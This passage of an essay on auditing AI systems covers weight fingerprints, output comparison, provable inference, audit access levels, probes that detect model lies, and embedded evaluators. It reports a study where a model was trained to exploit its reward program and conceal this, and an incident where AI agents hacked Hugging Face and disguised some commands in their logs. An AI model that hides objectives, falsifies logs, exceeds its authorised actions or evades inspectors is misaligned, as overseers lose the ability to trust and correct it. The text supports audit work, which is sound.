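The easiest check is to compare file fingerprints, also called cryptographic hashes. A standard algorithm such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A certifier who has tested the lender's network can compute the fingerprint of its weights, which fill a file of about 49 kilobytes, then sign and date it. A year later, an inspector can compute the fingerprint of the file on the lender's server and check that it matches the signed one. Even for a large language model, the computer has to read the file only once.

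*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) recommends signed fingerprints for datasets as well as weights. The lender should also fingerprint the approval threshold and the code that turns an application form into 20 numbers, because changing either can reverse a decision without changing the weights. A match proves that two files are identical, but not that the server uses that file for its decisions. A mismatch does not show how much has changed, since even saving the same weights in a different number format produces one.

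An inspector who cannot access the files can compare outputs instead, which is easy for the lender's network. The certifier keeps the assessed version's estimates for 3,000 applications, and the inspector later sends the same applications to the deployed system. If every estimate matches, the inspector can conclude from the 3/p rule, with 95% confidence, that the two versions differ on fewer than one such application in a thousand.

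A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so the inspector has to compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose the assessed model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute 50% of the time. The inspector needs about 270 answers to tell them apart with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the substitution. If the substitute says "yes" 59% of the time, the inspector needs about 26,000. Combining many questions helps, but failing to find a difference never proves that the models are the same. A provider could also recognise the inspector's questions and send only those to the assessed model.

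Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) likewise calls judging a model by its output unreliable, and describes a cryptographic alternative. The provider first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then attach to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. Anthropic's system uses a type of proof called a zkSNARK, which a customer can check without seeing the weights. (The "zk" stands for "zero-knowledge".)

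Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C, and that each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. An inspector can instead choose a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

which takes about three million. If C is wrong, the test misses the error at most half the time, and 20 such tests all miss it less than once in a million. Proof systems use related random checks and add cryptography to hide the weights.

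Producing the proof, however, takes far more computing than producing the answer. Anthropic's open-source prototype, FlashProve, has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). An answer that normally takes ten seconds of computing would therefore need about 12 to 16 minutes. A provider could reduce the total computing by committing to all its answers as it gives them and proving only those that an inspector later picks at random. Proving one answer in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to the provider's computing. If 1% of answers came from another model, proving 300 randomly chosen answers would reveal this with 95% probability.

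Such a proof links an answer to a set of weights. It does not establish that the answer is right, and it shows that someone has assessed those weights only if the certifier signed the same commitment. It could still help in disputes like the one between CK and Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In principle, a credit agency could prove to an applicant that it had scored her with the same secret formula as everyone else.

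### What happened in a given decision?

An inspector can replay a refusal by the lender's network using a stored copy of the weights and a short log entry. The entry holds the 20 input values, the threshold, the estimate and the fingerprint of the weights in about 120 bytes, so a million decisions take up about 120 megabytes. The lender does not have to log the network's internal activity, because running the same weights on the same input reproduces it. The inspector can also compute new explanations for an old decision, such as whether a lower debt figure would have led to approval.

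An inspector can confirm by replay that the recorded network turns the recorded input into the recorded estimate. The inspector needs documents and witnesses to establish whether the applicant's debts were really 48% of her income, and whether the loan officer who signed the refusal thought about the case at all.

Systems built on language models leave more kinds of evidence, and some of it disappears quickly. The table lists some of Dehghantanha and Homayoun's nine categories of evidence, in the order they propose collecting them.

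| Evidence | How long it lasts | Who can usually obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the chip's memory | Until the next request or sooner | Hardly anyone, unless recording was already on |
| Full text given to the model, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents | Lost with the request unless logged | The company using the model, if it kept a log |
| Requests, responses and routing decisions | As long as the log | The company using the model |
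| The collection of documents that the model searches | Changes whenever staff update it | The company using the model, as a dated copy |
| Weights | Stable | The model's provider |
| Training data and history | Most stable | The original developer |

The company that first notices a harm often cannot get the evidence that could best explain its cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give an invented example in which a financial adviser's AI assistant starts to recommend a fraudulent product. The model's provider examines the training data and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples. The advisory firm has only its own logs and documents, and can show that the retrieved documents alone do not reproduce the fault. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully, but cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs. By then the provider has also updated the model. Their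 procedure has not yet been tried on a set of real investigations, but the division of evidence they describe is realistic.

Credit decisions can involve similar chains. A lender might buy a score from an agency that uses another company's language model to summarise court records. The lender's log contains the score, the agency's contains the summary, and only the third company knows which version of the model wrote it. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the retrieved documents, the settings or later processing. The organisation that owes the applicant an explanation may then be unable to reconstruct the decision.

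Inspectors lack what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call model version attestation, a verifiable, dated record linking an output to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. The AI Act's duty to keep logs is a step towards this, but the Act does not define such a record. Lenders could require one by contract. If every company in the chain stored the same reference number with its own fingerprint of the model, an inspector could at least link their records.

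### Levels of access

"Grey-box" access falls between black-box access (inputs and outputs only) and white-box access (weights and internal activity as well), but the term has no settled meaning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to logs, instructions and records of an agent's actions without the weights, while other researchers use it to mean partial access to the model itself. A contract or statute should therefore list the items an inspector will receive.

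Access usually depends on who the inspector is. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own staff typically have white-box access, hired auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Outside researchers and users have only black-box access, though they often notice failures that do not appear in controlled tests.

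In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that inspectors need more than black-box access, which leaves them searching for failures largely by trial and error. An inspector who has the weights can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure, study the model's internal activity, or train a copy a little further to see whether an apparently absent ability was only suppressed. If a filter blocks harmful answers, black-box tests examine the model and filter together, so they may not reveal what the model would do if the filter failed. Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

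These are good reasons to expect more from a white-box audit, but they don't show how much each kind of access helps with a particular task, or whether an inspector could do as well with more queries.

### When data or computing power can replace access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained a small network, called a probe, to do the auditor's work for each of three audit tasks. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it received and its number of weights, which they used to measure computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the raw scores behind the answer and then the activity of the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times.

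| Task | Models audited | Queries or transcripts | Weights in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

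The classifiers had five inputs, one of which indicated group membership. Goyal and colleagues trained each on its own artificial data and rewarded or penalised unequal treatment to different degrees, so the gaps between groups varied widely. Larger probes reduced the average error in estimating the gap by 0.02 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. For probes with at least 10,000 weights, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone were enough for an accurate estimate. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs.

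An inspector of a real lender would often not need the probe, because they could compare the two groups' approval rates directly. When approval rates are near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points with 50 applicants from each group, and 1.4 points with 10,000 from each. The probe is useful mainly when the inspector can send very few queries.

**Substituted answers.** An imagined developer, asked for the model's response to one applicant, instead reports its response to a similar applicant who received the opposite decision with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that the probe would rate a random substituted response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe saw only yes-or-no predictions, its result stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or weights it had. On average,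 access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

Neither data nor computing power could replace access in this task. But even with every layer visible, the average was only about 0.69, which is a weak basis for an accusation. The auditor in the experiment did not have the weights. An inspector who had them could run the model on the original applicant and compare the answer directly, without a probe.

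**Lies.** The researchers used transcripts in which a language model had to judge whether a statement was true. In some, hidden instructions told the model to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed those instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score on the same measure as before by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times as large raised its score by at most 0.035.

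More data therefore made up for most, but not all, of the missing access. The results varied by model, however. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and for Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little of another.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of an answer to a user with harmful intentions or misdescribing the model's own character. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, the probe for Llama did no better than guessing. More data usually made these results slightly worse, and more access did too for some lies, probably because the probe had learned details of its training examples. The internal detectors that Seth and Sankarapu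 recommend could fail in the same way.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each audit purpose. This is sensible, but their figures are too specific to serve as standards. Their small classifiers are far simpler than most commercial models, and their trade-off charts show only the run, out of 64, that scored best on the test data, so the probes look somewhat better than a typical auditor's would.

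### Finding a planted objective

In the 2025 Anthropic paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model learned that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

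This is direct evidence for Casper and colleagues' position, but it is not strong because there were only four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more. Researchers had also planted the objective through training documents, which left traces to search for. An objective that arose by accident might leave fewer. The experiment does show that an inspector can talk to a model at length, find nothing conclusive and still miss something that other evidence would reveal.

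### What public authorities can demand

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the authority that supervises a high-risk system can demand full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data, if necessary by remote connection. For a bank's credit model, this is normally the authority that already supervises the bank. The authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. These powers will be of little use against credit models before December 2027, when the Act's duties for these models begin to apply.

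The order is reasonable for a group-fairness audit, where Goyal and colleagues found that access to the model's internals added little. It fits neural networks less well in other respects. The lender's source code describes how to train and run the network, but the weights determine its decisions, and Article 74 does not mention weights. A supervisor with the data, the documentation and a working connection to the model could measure error rates and check the bank's declared accuracy, but without the weights it could not obtain a formal proof about the network or independently check its fingerprint.

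Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate such a model when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or when it is investigating risks that could affect the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording is broad enough to cover the model's weights, though a company might contest this. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office could test for dangerous abilities and compare the results with the company's own, but no test could prove that the model has no hidden objective.

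Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any American state. These audits can check whether a company follows its published safety policy. Whether they can also check the company's claims about its models will depend on the access auditors receive.

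### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have gone further voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced an agreement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

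Three METR reviews at Anthropic show the difference access makes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Its reasons are that the models probably cannot act covertly on a large scale, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

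In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October. They had the internal version of the report but none of the wider access announced that month. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

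The reviewers could check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence in the report, but not whether that evidence was accurate or complete, because they had no independent records to compare it with. Agreement based mainly on a model's limited abilities also may not last long, since each new model is likely to be more capable. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

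METR had much more evidence for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic supplied extensive internal data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Outside readers of the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster.

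Greater access let METR examine the underlying data, but it also left the public with less of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge which is best.

Reviews can also change what a company writes. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. An appendix describes how the two versions differ, so readers can see what changed after METR's first assessment.

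### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings and let three outside researchers examine how the agents had behaved. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the incident because the law's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow.

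The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI agreed to seven questions and could redact anything that was not public. Earlier incidents, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers could not query the model that had mainly caused the breach.

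The researchers did receive more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was enough to reconstruct the main events and estimate that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The original plan allowed for two days on site. The researchers returned once to ask how OpenAI had compiled the data, and again after they reported that the data were incomplete and OpenAI offered a larger set. A small part of the relevant activity was still missing. An inspector who relies on records the company selects may not notice such gaps, and the two return visits helped considerably here.

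The logs were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions by making one command look like another. The falsifications METR saw were small, but they show why a system that logs an agent's actions should store the logs where the agent cannot alter them.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) measured a related danger. A small language model wrote audit reports on 60 policy passages, using evidence from inside another model. In one version of the experiment, that evidence belonged to a different passage. Human reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports as largely correct even though those reports badly misused the irrelevant evidence, and only 3 of the 39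 warned that the evidence was weak. A stronger model might do better, but an inspector who relies on AI to sift internal records should deliberately include some irrelevant ones and check whether the AI flags them.

The inquiry could not establish whether OpenAI's own report was accurate or whether its remedies would prevent another breach. METR did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

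### Trade secrets and security

Companies have reasons to limit access. A competitor who obtained an advanced model's weights would benefit from enormous spending on research and computing, and a criminal could remove the model's safeguards. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Even black-box access carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used it to recover training data, work out a model's properties or train a cheaper copy.

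Companies also have less reason to refuse inspectors black-box access, because any paying customer already has it. For weights and training data, Casper and colleagues propose physical, technical and legal safeguards: inspectors would work on the company's premises, run experiments without taking a copy away, and face penalties for disclosure. The Hugging Face inquiry used on-site access. The CJEU's rule on trade secrets in credit scoring follows the same approach, with disclosure only to an authority or court. Cryptographic proofs could let inspectors verify a few narrow claims, such as which model gave an answer, without revealing trade secrets.

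None of this lets the public check the inspector. The usual safeguard is independence, and Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but financial independence does not remove every pressure. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that not wanting to discourage them from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about what to write and redact, though it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. A second inspector with the same access could also repeat the most important analyses. This would test a redacted finding better than trusting the first inspector, especially since analysts who study a network's circuits often reach different results.

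A bank supervisor faces fewer of these difficulties because it already handles confidential records and does not need an invitation to inspect a lender. It can keep a copy of the lender's 49-kilobyte file and use it to rerun any refusal that an applicant disputes.
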